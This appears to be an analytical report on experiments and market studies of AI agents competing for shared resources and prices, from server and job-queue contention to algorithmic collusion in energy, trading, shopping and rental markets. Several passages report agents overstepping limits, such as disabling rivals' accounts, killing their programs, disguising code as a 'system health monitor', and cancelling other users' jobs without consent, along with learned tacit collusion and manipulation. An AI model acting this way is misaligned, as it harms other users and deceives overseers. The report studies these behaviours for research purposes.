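| First 6 | A, stage 1 | A, stage 1 | A, stage 1 |
| Next 6 | C, stage 1 | B, stage 1 | C, stage 1 |
| Last 8 | A, stage 2, then C, stage 2 | C, stage 1, then 2 hours idle | A, stage 2, then 4 hours idle |
| Finished jobs | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When A and C cooperate, they use exactly 20 hours. Each pays $180 for its first stage, receives $500 and pays $120 for its second. By the time B gets a turn, only expensive hours remain. B's first stage would cost $900, but B has only $180.

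In plain queue order, all three agents complete their first stage within 18 hours and have $500 each. The two remaining cheap hours are too few for a second stage, which would cost $600 in the expensive period, so no agent can finish. Huang and colleagues note that an agent needs some form of help from another to complete its second stage.

They nevertheless count a run as a failure if some agents use up the cheap hours and another can't finish its job. Each job needs ten cheap hours, so at most two of the three can be completed, and the coalition completed two. B still has a real grievance, because in plain queue order it would have completed its first stage and received $500. Whether the coalition did more harm than good depends on how much two finished jobs are worth compared with three half-finished ones.

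A and C weren't hoarding, because they took only the hours they needed. But some of their written reasoning shows a wish to exclude others. C noted that advancing A "removes Agent B from the competition entirely", and in one trial A chose C because this would create "instability for my competitors at no cost to me". The experiment would have been a better test of hoarding with 30 cheap hours, because all three agents could then have finished in queue order, and A and C could have excluded B only by taking hours they didn't need.

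The $80 fee for advancing another agent shortened the alliance between A and C. A paid to advance C, C paid to advance A, and A finished its job. A then had nothing to gain by paying another $80 to help C. B was next in the queue, but its first stage needed more than the four remaining cheap hours. C's second stage would have fitted exactly, but C was stuck behind B and got nothing for the $80 it had paid to help A.

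Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolisation failures with the fee. The drop follows partly from how they define these failures, because A and C no longer used all the cheap hours. But the fee cut the number of finished jobs from two to one, and B was no better off. Letting C go ahead of B for the last four hours would have left B no worse off and allowed a second job to finish.

### Requests that overload a server

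Huang and colleagues also tested what they call competitive resource overreach. Five agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech share a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each requests between 2 and 8 units, and more computing power improves its output. If the requests add up to 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, agent $i$, having requested $x_i$, receives

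$$x_i\left(\frac{20}{\text{total requests}}\right)^2$$

If all five agents request 4 units, each receives 4. If all five request 8, each receives only 2, and half of the server's capacity is lost. An agent that cares only about its own output should still request 8, whatever the others do.

| Units an agent receives | Others request 4 each | Others request 8 each |
|---|---|---|
| It requests 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
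| It requests 8 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

The agents had two goals, to produce good output and to avoid overloading the server. One version of the instructions ranked the agents' own output first, another ranked protecting the server first, and a third did not rank the goals. Each version ran for five rounds, with three repetitions. The agents overloaded the server less when the instructions did not put their own output first, but no version prevented overloading entirely. Although all the agents received a report on allocations and losses after every round, some kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back.

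This is congestion, since an agent requests 8 units because it can use them and gains nothing from the losses it causes the others. Much of the damage also comes from the server's rule. If the server had divided its 20 units in proportion to the requests, five requests for 8 would have given each agent 4 units and wasted nothing. The squared term penalises excess demand, but not enough to make restraint worthwhile for a single agent. When the others request 4 each, the exponent would have to be at least five to remove the gain from requesting more.

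### Similar agents that crowd the same resource

Agents can also overload a resource because they all react to it the same way. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth, with no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,000.

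The ratio doesn't show how much capacity the flood wasted, because Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have handled, and 117 may have been close to its limit. There is also no sign that an agent wanted to keep the others out. But a hoarder could flood a queue in the same way, so the number of requests alone can't establish a motive.

Agents sometimes leave capacity unused at their own expense, which makes hoarding an unlikely explanation. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other almost empty, which raised the average journey from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so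 none of them was profiting from the congestion.

People who shared the roads with agents increasingly took the emptier road. In groups of 15 agents and five people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 minutes for the people. The agents had avoided the emptier road, though someone who saw only these averages might suspect the people of keeping it for themselves.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates the effect of similar choices from the effect of total demand. Groups of nine agents saw the same record of past results, and each agent chose a resource to request. In one version, all nine also received the same number, and in another, each received a different one. Groups running on OpenAI's Sol completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs when the numbers differed, compared with 5.12 when they were the same. Across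 all 24 groups, the most popular resource received almost the same number of requests in both versions (158 and 160 out of 216), but the requests were spread more evenly across groups when the numbers differed. Different numbers also helped groups running on Gemini, while agents running on Claude Haiku chose the same resource in every version.

### Agents that lock each other out

In another experiment by Anthropic, agents did deliberately exclude one another. Three copies of the same model each had to convert the software on a shared server into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, they disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one such script an innocuous name and a comment containing the words "pretend to be a system health monitor".

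Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of those episodes one agent locked the others out before restoring their access.

The agents clearly meant to keep one another off the server, but none of them was holding spare capacity. Their instructions could not all be carried out, and no agent could sell the server or raise a price by controlling it. The experiment shows that current models can use the techniques a hoarder would need, but not that they would use them for profit when there is enough capacity for everyone.

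### Separate agents for separate users

Experiments with a shared budget are closer to how companies use agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that serves all the users. It tested 77 scenarios in four settings, usually running each scenario 20 times.

In the first setting, between four and 16 researchers want computing jobs done overnight and share a budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically. At the planned speeds, they use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after just over five hours. Ninety of the jobs need 15 hours each, so none of those 90 finishes unless someone intervenes. If the agents cancelled the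 less important jobs early, the budget could cover all 40 of one researcher's tests for a product launch and five of another's ten experiments.

The second setting is a queue for software changes. Four users each want a change included before a deadline, but there are only one or two machines to test the changes. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to move routine appointments to make room for urgent patients. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, for teams whose agents could message each other. The clinic figures are for scenarios in which information about a patient arrived over several calls.

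| Setting and model | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget, Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Token budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue, Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Software queue, Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 85% |
| Clinic, Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 60% |

Teams that couldn't send messages did worst with the token budget, reaching 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Inaction explains much of the poor performance. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Uncancelled jobs kept using tokens without finishing. This affects other users in the same way as hoarding, but the agent running the jobs gains nothing from them.

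Some agents deliberately took capacity from others. The cluster's rules let any agent cancel any job. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents averaged 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did so. These counts rely on Sonnet 5's judgement of whether the owner had agreed, which Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human judgement.

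Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. When the budget covers only a third of the work, someone has to stop jobs, and an agent that does so without asking may be setting priorities the group has failed to set. Or it may be favouring its own user, and the group's score doesn't show which.

Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. Even leaders that could only give advice had this effect, although users had told their agents to follow the leader's decisions. In the hardest software-queue scenario, just telling Opus 5 agents which changes mattered most raised the result from 65% to 97%, so these agents don't appear to have been hoarding capacity. The same information raised the result for Sonnet 5 agents only from 55% to 67%, but they reached 95% when the owner of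 the least important change was also instructed to stand down.

In the clinic, agents were often too reluctant to take capacity from others. More than half of the urgent patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time got a later appointment because the agents didn't move a routine one. When Sonnet 5 failed, it usually offered an alternative, such as a place on a waiting list.

### Learning agents as power generators

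Electricity simulations come closer to withholding for profit, because a generator that holds back capacity can gain from a higher price on the power it still sells. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) simulated the UK's 2018 electricity market, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. All accepted plants received the same price, as in Australia's market. One company, or several acting as one, learned its bids by trial and error, while the rest offered their power at cost.

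With bids capped at £600 per megawatt-hour, average prices stayed between £70 and £100 when the learner controlled a small or moderate share of capacity, but rose to between £170 and £220 when it controlled the largest groups. Kell and colleagues put the first price rises at about 11% of total capacity and the big jump at about 35%. These thresholds are approximate because the study tested only 12 companies and groups. One group had about 26% of capacity and the next larger one had 35%, so the jump could lie anywhere between them. With a cap of £150, prices stayed between roughly £60 and £80, however much capacity the learner controlled.

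The largest group most often bid the maximum of £600 and next most often bid zero, as one would expect from a seller that uses some plants to raise the price and makes sure the others sell. The group may therefore have been engaging in economic withholding, though a £600 bid that the market accepts sets the price without withholding any power. The learner could not leave a plant out of the market, and Kell and colleagues list that option as future work.

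A bigger problem is that the learner's reward was the average market price, which Kell and colleagues consider close to profit. This reward leaves out the profit that a seller gives up on withheld units, so the simulation may exaggerate how far a real company would go to raise prices. The reward also makes the small companies' bids hard to interpret. The smallest, with about 3% of capacity, bid £600 even more often than the largest group, but it could hardly affect the average price, so its reward gave little information about which bids were good.

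The simulation also does not show whether separate companies would learn to cooperate, because a single learner made all of each group's decisions. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) gives each of four generators its own learning algorithm, which maximises that generator's profit. The generators supply a small network with fixed demand and limited power lines. Each divides its capacity into blocks and sets a price for every block. It sees its own sales and profit and the market prices across the network, but not its rivals' bids.

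The researchers run three tests for collusion, since high profits alone do not prove it. First, like Calvano and colleagues, they force one generator to compete and check whether its rivals punish it and later stop. Second, they retrain the generators with little memory and little weight on future profit to see whether prices fall. Third, they have the generators take turns switching to the bid with the highest immediate profit. The first to switch should gain at once but end up worse off as the others follow. Some learned strategies kept prices above the competitive level and showed signs of collusion, while in other cases prices were high without clear evidence of it.

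Generators in this market always offer all their capacity, so physical withholding is again impossible. A generator could still withhold economically by pricing a block so high that the operator uses a rival's instead, which *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets* (2025) calls financial withholding. High profits and punished price cuts can occur with or without such unused blocks, so measuring withholding would require counting the blocks that went unsold even though the market price covered their cost.

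Agents choose their output directly in Cournot experiments such as the one by Lin and colleagues. But the firms in that experiment had no fixed capacity, so it can't show how much capacity they would have left idle.

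## Simulations of price manipulation by trading and selling agents

Each purchase of an asset raises the price of the next one, so a trader who knows that the asset is underpriced has a reason to hold back, much as a large generator has a reason to withhold capacity. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether trading algorithms with the same private information learn to hold back together.

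### Two informed traders

In the simulated market, a new asset trades in each period and expires at the end of it, like an option on its last day. Its value averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 1. Four kinds of trader take part.

- Two speculators know the value before they trade. Each is a Q-learning algorithm that chooses among 15 order sizes and remembers only the last period's price and value.
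- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the value, such as a need for cash.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news. They buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above 1, and they trade more the wider the gap.
- A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them.

In the main version, the market maker's formula raises the price by about 0.002 for each unit bought, which makes the speculators Cournot competitors. The table shows a period in which the asset is worth 2 and noise traders don't trade. The middle row gives the order size that corresponds to the algorithms' average collusion index of 0.75.

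| | Each speculator buys | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 |
| Learned behaviour | 146 | 1.58 | 60.8 |
| One owner controls both | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 |

The index of 0.75 reflects only a modest gain in profit, because even a perfect cartel in this setting would earn just 12.5% more than competing speculators. The algorithms earned about 10% more. The effect on prices was larger. The gap between price and value widened by about a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.42, so anyone who uses the price to judge the asset's value will be further off.

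### A threat triggered by prices

The speculators can't see each other's orders, but they can infer them from the price when there is little noise. If one speculator in the example raised its order from 146 to 177, the price would be 1.65 instead of 1.58, and its rival would see the difference in the next period.

Dou and colleagues tested whether the algorithms had learned to react to such differences. After trading had settled, they added an unexpected noise order. The speculators ignored tiny orders, but when the order was at least 2.5% of a speculator's usual order, both traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount regardless of the noise order's size. They returned to normal after about two periods. The researchers also forced one speculator to trade more for a single period. It gained immediately, but both then traded aggressively and lost money.

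In the most convincing test, removing the last price from the speculators' memory reduced the collusion index to zero, so the high profits depended on watching prices. In the noise-order test, the speculators punished each other although neither had cheated, as Green and Porter's theory of hidden price cuts predicts.

The algorithms learned this without any model of their rival. During random exploration, large orders looked profitable. Once both speculators placed them regularly, large orders earned less, and the algorithms lowered their estimates of how profitable they were. Through occasional experiments, the algorithms then found that small orders earned more after a period in which the price had moved only moderately. Small orders also kept the next price movement moderate, so the algorithms continued to place them. After a large price movement, large orders were still the best choice,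 and they served as the punishment.

This kind of collusion dominated only when the standard deviation of noise trading was below about 2.7 units, or roughly 2% of a speculator's typical order. Most real markets are probably much noisier.

### "Artificial stupidity"

When noise was above about 20 units, the index rose again, this time because the speculators had learned to undervalue large orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

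If the noise has a standard deviation of 100 and the rival buys 146 units of an asset worth 2, the most profitable reply is to buy 177 units, which earns about 2 more on average than buying 146. But noise typically changes the profit on a 177-unit order by about 35 in either direction. The algorithm gives each new result a weight of 1%, so half of its estimate comes from its last 69 tries. Noise alone therefore puts the estimate off by about 2.5, which is more than the gain from buying 177 units instead of 146.

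Bad luck has a more lasting effect on the algorithm than good luck. After a run of bad luck with large orders, the algorithm stops using them, so its low estimate of their value stays uncorrected. After a run of good luck, it keeps using them, and the estimate comes back down. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so the algorithm abandons them more often. Since both speculators do this, both earn more. "They just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal," Dou says in Rogelberg (2025), *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*.

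More noise strengthened the bias and weakened the threat. When the researchers forced one speculator in the noisy market to trade more, that speculator gained, its rival lost, and neither changed its behaviour afterwards. How much the speculators valued future profit had almost no effect on the index in the noisy market, but in the quiet market the index was higher when they valued future profit more.

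Dou and colleagues acknowledge that, by the standard Calvano and colleagues apply to sellers, this may be a failure to learn rather than collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word "collusion" for conduct without agreement or intent. Random choice alone made the algorithms try each order size about 1.3 million times on average, so too little exploration doesn't explain the failure. The algorithms forgot most of what they had tried. A learning rate that shrank over time should reduce this forgetting, but Dou and colleagues kept it fixed, as they say real applications often do.

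Such a bias may not last long where trading firms compete to improve their software. A rival could place larger orders without being punished. In the example, the rival would need to compare about 2,000 trades of each size to detect the gain reliably, which is not many for a high-frequency firm.

Who pays for the speculators' profits also depends on the noise. The table gives average gains and losses per period, with the two speculators combined.

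| Standard deviation of noise | Speculators | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +108 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +108 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +109 | +16 | −125 |

Most of these profits come from knowing the value, not from collusion. Two competing speculators would have earned about 98 together.

Dou and colleagues also found the learning bias in markets with few information-insensitive investors, regardless of the noise level. They argue that the market maker then concentrates on working out the asset's value, so speculators must trade cautiously to protect what they know, and prices reveal too little for threats to work. The simulation is weak evidence for this explanation because, with their settings, the market maker's formula gives its estimate of the value a weight of only 0.4%. The main change is that each unit traded moves the price 100 times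 as much as in the main market, which also magnifies the effect of noise. A noise level of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as a level of 10 in the main market, at which the learning bias was already starting to replace the threat.

### Traders that plan ahead

These speculators react only to what has just happened. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the same three researchers study speculators whose software also predicts how a trade now will affect later prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented the study to a wider audience in October. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the study as work in progress.

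After good news about an asset, the speculators buy together and push the price above the asset's new value. Positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price is rising, push it higher still. The speculators then sell together, and the price falls back to that value. After bad news, they can do the same in reverse.

The profit comes from the followers, as in the theory of trade-based manipulation. Suppose again that a share is worth $100 and that each share bought or sold moves the price by $1. Two speculators buy five shares each, which costs them $1,055 and raises the price to $110. Followers buy ten more, at $111 to $120. The speculators then sell their ten shares at prices falling from $119 to $110, for a total of $1,145 and a profit of $90. The followers have paid $155 more than their shares are worth.

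The speculators would lose $10 if nobody followed them, or if other traders recognised the bubble and sold ten shares at its peak. The study's model therefore includes arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing, but limits how much they can do. A related paper in the American Economic Association's *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026) session examines bubbles that persist because arbitrageurs fail to coordinate against them.

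The speculators also have to trust each other. At the peak, the speculator that sells all five of its shares first receives $585, and the other receives $560. Each therefore wants to start selling slightly before the other, and if both expect this, neither has much reason to help build the bubble. An early seller is also difficult to punish, because if it sells before the price has risen far, the other has no large bubble to exclude it from.

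In the simulations, the planning algorithms overcame both problems without communicating. They learned a more complex version of the price-triggered threat, with linked triggers that cover the rise and the fall. The simpler Q-learning speculators did not learn this pattern. The planning speculators settled on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong, so the result depends on followers who keep buying into rising prices even though they repeatedly lose money.

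### Platforms and sellers that exploit shopping agents

AI agents that shop for people can also have predictable weaknesses. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites the ACES benchmark, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar biases. The paper also cites the Magentic Marketplace study, in which agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, a bias that a seller could exploit without saying anything false. Responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

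Affonso simulated a market with one platform, six sellers of differing quality and one shopping agent. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on what sellers pay. It can also award badges and add decoys, products that make another product look better by comparison. Sellers choose how much to pay for a prominent position and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent. The platform and the sellers learn by Q-learning and never communicate.

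The shopping agent doesn't learn. It scores each product on quality and price, adds bonuses for features such as a high position, a badge or a tailored description, and is more likely to choose products with higher scores. The agent is 3.3 times as likely to choose a product with a bonus of 1.2 as an otherwise identical product without it. This is about the ratio between the top and bottom halves of the list in the ACES result.

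Affonso ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds each and measured buyers' surplus over the last 40% of rounds. Surplus was defined as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Buyers' surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learned, buyers gained, because the better sellers had higher margins and could afford more tailoring, so tailored descriptions tended to belong to better products. When the platform ranked by payment, this link between tailoring and quality broke, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

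Affonso concludes that the joint harm is more than double what independent strategies would cause. Affonso calculates the expected harm of 17.4% by subtracting the sellers' 9.6% benefit from the platform's 27.0% harm. This correctly measures how the strategies interact, but it can overstate the sellers' importance. The platform alone caused almost three quarters of the joint harm, and the sellers' learning raised the harm from 27.0% to 37.1%.

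In a further test, Affonso fixed the weight of payments in the ranking. Sellers' learning helped buyers at every weight tested from 0 to 0.67 and badly harmed them at 1, where quality no longer counted. Affonso calls the threshold effectively binary, but no test used a weight between 0.67 and 1, so the harm could grow gradually over that range.

The agent's preference for high positions mattered most, causing a 29.4% loss when it was the only bias. Without it, tailored descriptions alone left buyers better off. Across 82 variations of the simulation, the harm disappeared only when Affonso removed the agent's biases.

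The platform and sellers would each exploit the agent whatever the other did. Despite the paper's title, this is not tacit collusion in the usual sense, where each side holds back for fear of how the other will respond. They also mainly distort rankings and descriptions, so it is not strictly price manipulation.

Actual language models may be harder to exploit than a fixed formula. The buyers in Karten and colleagues' used-car market, for instance, grew more cautious as a dishonest seller took over more of the identities. Affonso's agent does not adapt in this way, and its users cannot switch to another platform. The ACES test used models from 2025, and newer ones may be less biased.

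### Assumed victims and missing data

Goldstein argues that simulations with AI agents are more credible than laboratory experiments with people because algorithms don't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is true of a Q-learning table, but language-model agents can sometimes tell the difference, as some of Andon Labs' agents did.

A larger problem is that the other participants in these markets follow rules that the researchers wrote. The information-insensitive investors never learn from their losses, the followers keep chasing rising prices, and the shopping agent keeps its biases for all 20,000 rounds. The simulations are good evidence that learning agents can find and exploit a fixed weakness, but they can't establish how long real traders or shopping agents would keep such a weakness once it cost them money.

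Dou and colleagues' speculators also learned slowly, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, that is between 231 days and about 1,600 years. Training them in a simulated market would be much faster, but as with Calvano's sellers, the collusion might break down if their partners changed.

*Ex Machina* compares how Q-learning algorithms and language models decide when to withdraw money from a mutual fund. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated but tended to withdraw too early. The language models came closer to the theoretical predictions, and they coordinated less because their beliefs differed.

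Trading data could settle some of these questions, but according to Goldstein, researchers don't have data on which traders use which algorithms. A regulator with records of individual accounts could look for price jumps caused by traders with no information, such as a fund that has to sell, and check whether informed accounts trade more aggressively right afterwards. Such a reaction would suggest a price-triggered threat. If the informed accounts don't react, but would consistently have earned more from larger orders, a learning bias is more likely.

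A coordinated bubble would be harder to identify. A regulator would see the same accounts buying early and selling to followers, but speculators who independently expect a trend would do this too. Better evidence would be each account repeatedly passing up a profitable chance to sell before the others. Dou and colleagues cite research by Chen, Peng and Zhou, who found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from retail investors who trade on price patterns. This finding supports the model's account of who loses but doesn't show that the strategies coordinate.

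Biases in shopping agents are much easier to test. A platform could show agents the same products in random order and measure how often their choices change, and an agent's developer could do the same without the platform's help.

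## Market data on pricing software and withheld supply

Market data can show whether prices rose after firms started using pricing software. But firms rarely announce that they use it, and they may adopt it while something else about their business is changing. Much of the work in the field studies goes into solving these two problems.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, and drivers can compare the prices in apps. Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the reported prices to study the software's effect.

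The researchers couldn't see which stations had the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary of the study. They tracked four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, how its prices reacted to crude oil shocks, and how they reacted to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

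A station might buy software because its manager is unusually capable or because local conditions are changing, and either could also affect its margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that supports the software makes it cheaper for all its stations, whatever is happening locally. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

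Margins rose only at stations with rivals, which suggests that the software did more than predict demand or wholesale prices better, since that should also have helped stations without rivals. In Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft, stations that adopted the software and had no rival in their postcode saw no significant change in average margins, and their highest prices fell. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, if both did. Prices also rose by 4 cents a litre when both adopted, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. The published study also covers markets with three stations, and margins again rose only where every station had adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%.

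This pattern fits collusion better than it fits Brown and MacKay's theory, in which one seller with faster software is enough to raise prices.

In the draft, the researchers also report that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. They take the delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude. If so, the algorithms learned much faster than Calvano's Q-learning sellers, which needed 850,000 rounds on average. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make only about 7,300 changes in a year. Suppliers train their software on past data first, which could explain the difference. But managers might also have needed a year to adjust the settings or trust the recommendations.

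Where both stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The researchers identified adopters partly by how quickly they responded to competitors, so this selection method may explain some of the result. It wouldn't explain why only the response to price cuts changed. The software could have learned to punish price cuts, or it could simply have been instructed to match lower prices.

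The biggest doubt is whether the breaks mark when stations adopted the software. If a local price war ended in July 2017, two neighbouring stations might both change how often they set prices and how quickly they responded to each other. Their margins would then rise, and the method could wrongly classify both as adopters. Using the brand's other stations to predict adoption reduces this risk, because a local price war shouldn't affect them. This works less well if the brand's head office changed its pricing policy at the same time as its software.

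The estimates also changed between versions. Assad's 2020 working paper estimated that margins rose 9% on average, and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. The 2021 draft used three signs of adoption instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The finding that margins rise only when all local rivals adopt did not change, so it is more reliable than any one percentage.

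UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes how Australia's four major petrol retailers changed the pattern of their price cycles, which raised margins by roughly 30%. The economist David Byrne compares this with documented cases of algorithm-assisted collusion in other countries, though a large rise in margins alone is not evidence that software was responsible.

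*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) also studies a petrol market, one in which an antitrust settlement cut off one firm's access to rapid price data while its competitors kept theirs. Margins rose, and the researchers explain that a firm that can't follow its rivals' prices closely is in effect committed to its own price, which softens competition. In Bichler's main experiments with language models, by contrast, hiding rivals' prices made sellers compete harder, though those experiments hid prices from both sellers and the settlement affected only one firm.

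### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay's theory draws on hourly prices from five large online retailers. In an early draft, they describe the products as over-the-counter drugs. They found that each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but that the intervals differed between firms. The faster firms also appeared to use automatic rules that responded to rivals' prices.

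Such differences can persist even when firms buy from the same supplier. MacKay and Brown cite a company that charges $249 a month for software that responds to competitors within 90 seconds and $79 for software that reprices every hour. A shop with few sales may not earn back the extra $170. According to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*, many retailers run their software once an hour or once a day, using recent information on sales and stock.

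The data are good evidence that online retailers don't all set prices at the same moment, contrary to the standard Bertrand model's assumption. They are weaker evidence that faster repricing raises prices, a conclusion that comes from Brown and MacKay's model. Brown and MacKay also show that simple algorithms can make prices differ more between shops, but a retailer's prices could also differ from its rivals' because it has lower costs or more loyal customers.

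### Amazon sellers that reset their prices

Pricing software at first lowered prices on Amazon. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers cut their prices by 16.93% when they started using repricing tools, and that market prices fell by 9.67%. One would expect this from programs that undercut the cheapest rival.

Companies that sell the software responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for a product and charge about $15. Every half hour, one of them undercuts the other by 10 cents. After a little over a day, the price would fall to $10 and neither would make a profit. But if one seller returns to $15 every 24 hours, a rival programmed to stay 10 cents below it will jump to $14.90. The lower of the two prices then averages about $12.60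 over the day and stays above cost.

The seller that resets its price upward loses sales until its rival follows, so it would do best to reset when few people are shopping. Klein's simulated Q-learning sellers developed a similar cycle, but on Amazon people designed the resets to avoid a price war. Musolff found that the strategy worked, so the initial fall in prices is a poor predictor of prices once sellers use more sophisticated rules.

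*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), a more recent study of Amazon, suggests that coordination could even lower prices. It models learning algorithms that choose both a price and an advertising bid. If the algorithms learn to bid less against each other, their advertising costs fall and they can charge less. The study finds that prices can fall below the competitive level when shoppers find it difficult to search. When shoppers compare more products, prices rise above that level, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Amazon's customers typically look at just 15 products.

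The study supports its model with a large set of Amazon data, but the researchers did not know which sellers used algorithms and inferred this from correlations between sellers' prices. Prices can also move together because sellers' costs do, or because the sellers are colluding, so the data are weaker evidence than direct records of software use would be.

### Rents set with shared software

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) identified many US landlords' pricing software from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media, and matched it with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the 37,216 apartment buildings in the data used pricing software. RealPage's YieldStar, later a subject of lawsuits, and its rival Lease Rent Options (LRO) dominated the market until the end of 2017. RealPage then bought LRO but continued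 to run it separately.

Shared software could raise rents by forecasting demand better than landlords can, or by recommending rents that maximise its users' combined profit. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out how the effects of these two mechanisms should differ.

| Comparison | Better forecasting | Coordination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users have lower rents and fewer empty flats | Users have higher rents and more empty flats | As forecasting predicts |
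| Users and non-users in a recovery | Users have higher rents and more empty flats | Users have higher rents and more empty flats | As both predict |
| Users in areas where more neighbours have the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents rise and occupancy falls | As coordination predicts |

During the recession, between 2008 and 2010, users of the software cut rents sooner than other landlords and filled more of their flats, which is the clearest evidence of better forecasting. The comparison between neighbourhoods suggests that there was also coordination. If strong demand alone had raised rents where the software was common, occupancy should have risen too. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also raise rents and leave more flats empty.

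To account for costs, the researchers estimated how tenants in ten cities respond to rents. They found that a 1% rise in one building's rent reduces demand for its flats by about 3.3%. Suppose a flat rents for $1,500. If the landlord maximises the profit of that building alone, this response implies a markup of about $460 and a marginal cost of about $1,040. If the landlord also takes the profits of the software's other users into account and the markup is $25 higher, the marginal cost must be about $1,015. People outside the firm see the same rent in both cases and can't see the cost, so they can't tell from the rent alone which case is right.

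Competition from similar buildings limits the markup a landlord can charge, but it shouldn't change what it costs to house a tenant. The researchers therefore calculated the costs implied by each assumption about pricing and checked which set was less related to the presence of similar buildings. Before the merger, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same program, with test statistics of 2.93 for YieldStar and 2.67 for LRO (values above 1.96 count as significant). It found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. After the merger, the test could not clearly distinguish full coordination from competition.

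The petrol study could not show this because Assad and colleagues didn't know whether neighbouring stations used the same software. In the rental market, the evidence points to a shared program rather than separate programs learning to collude.

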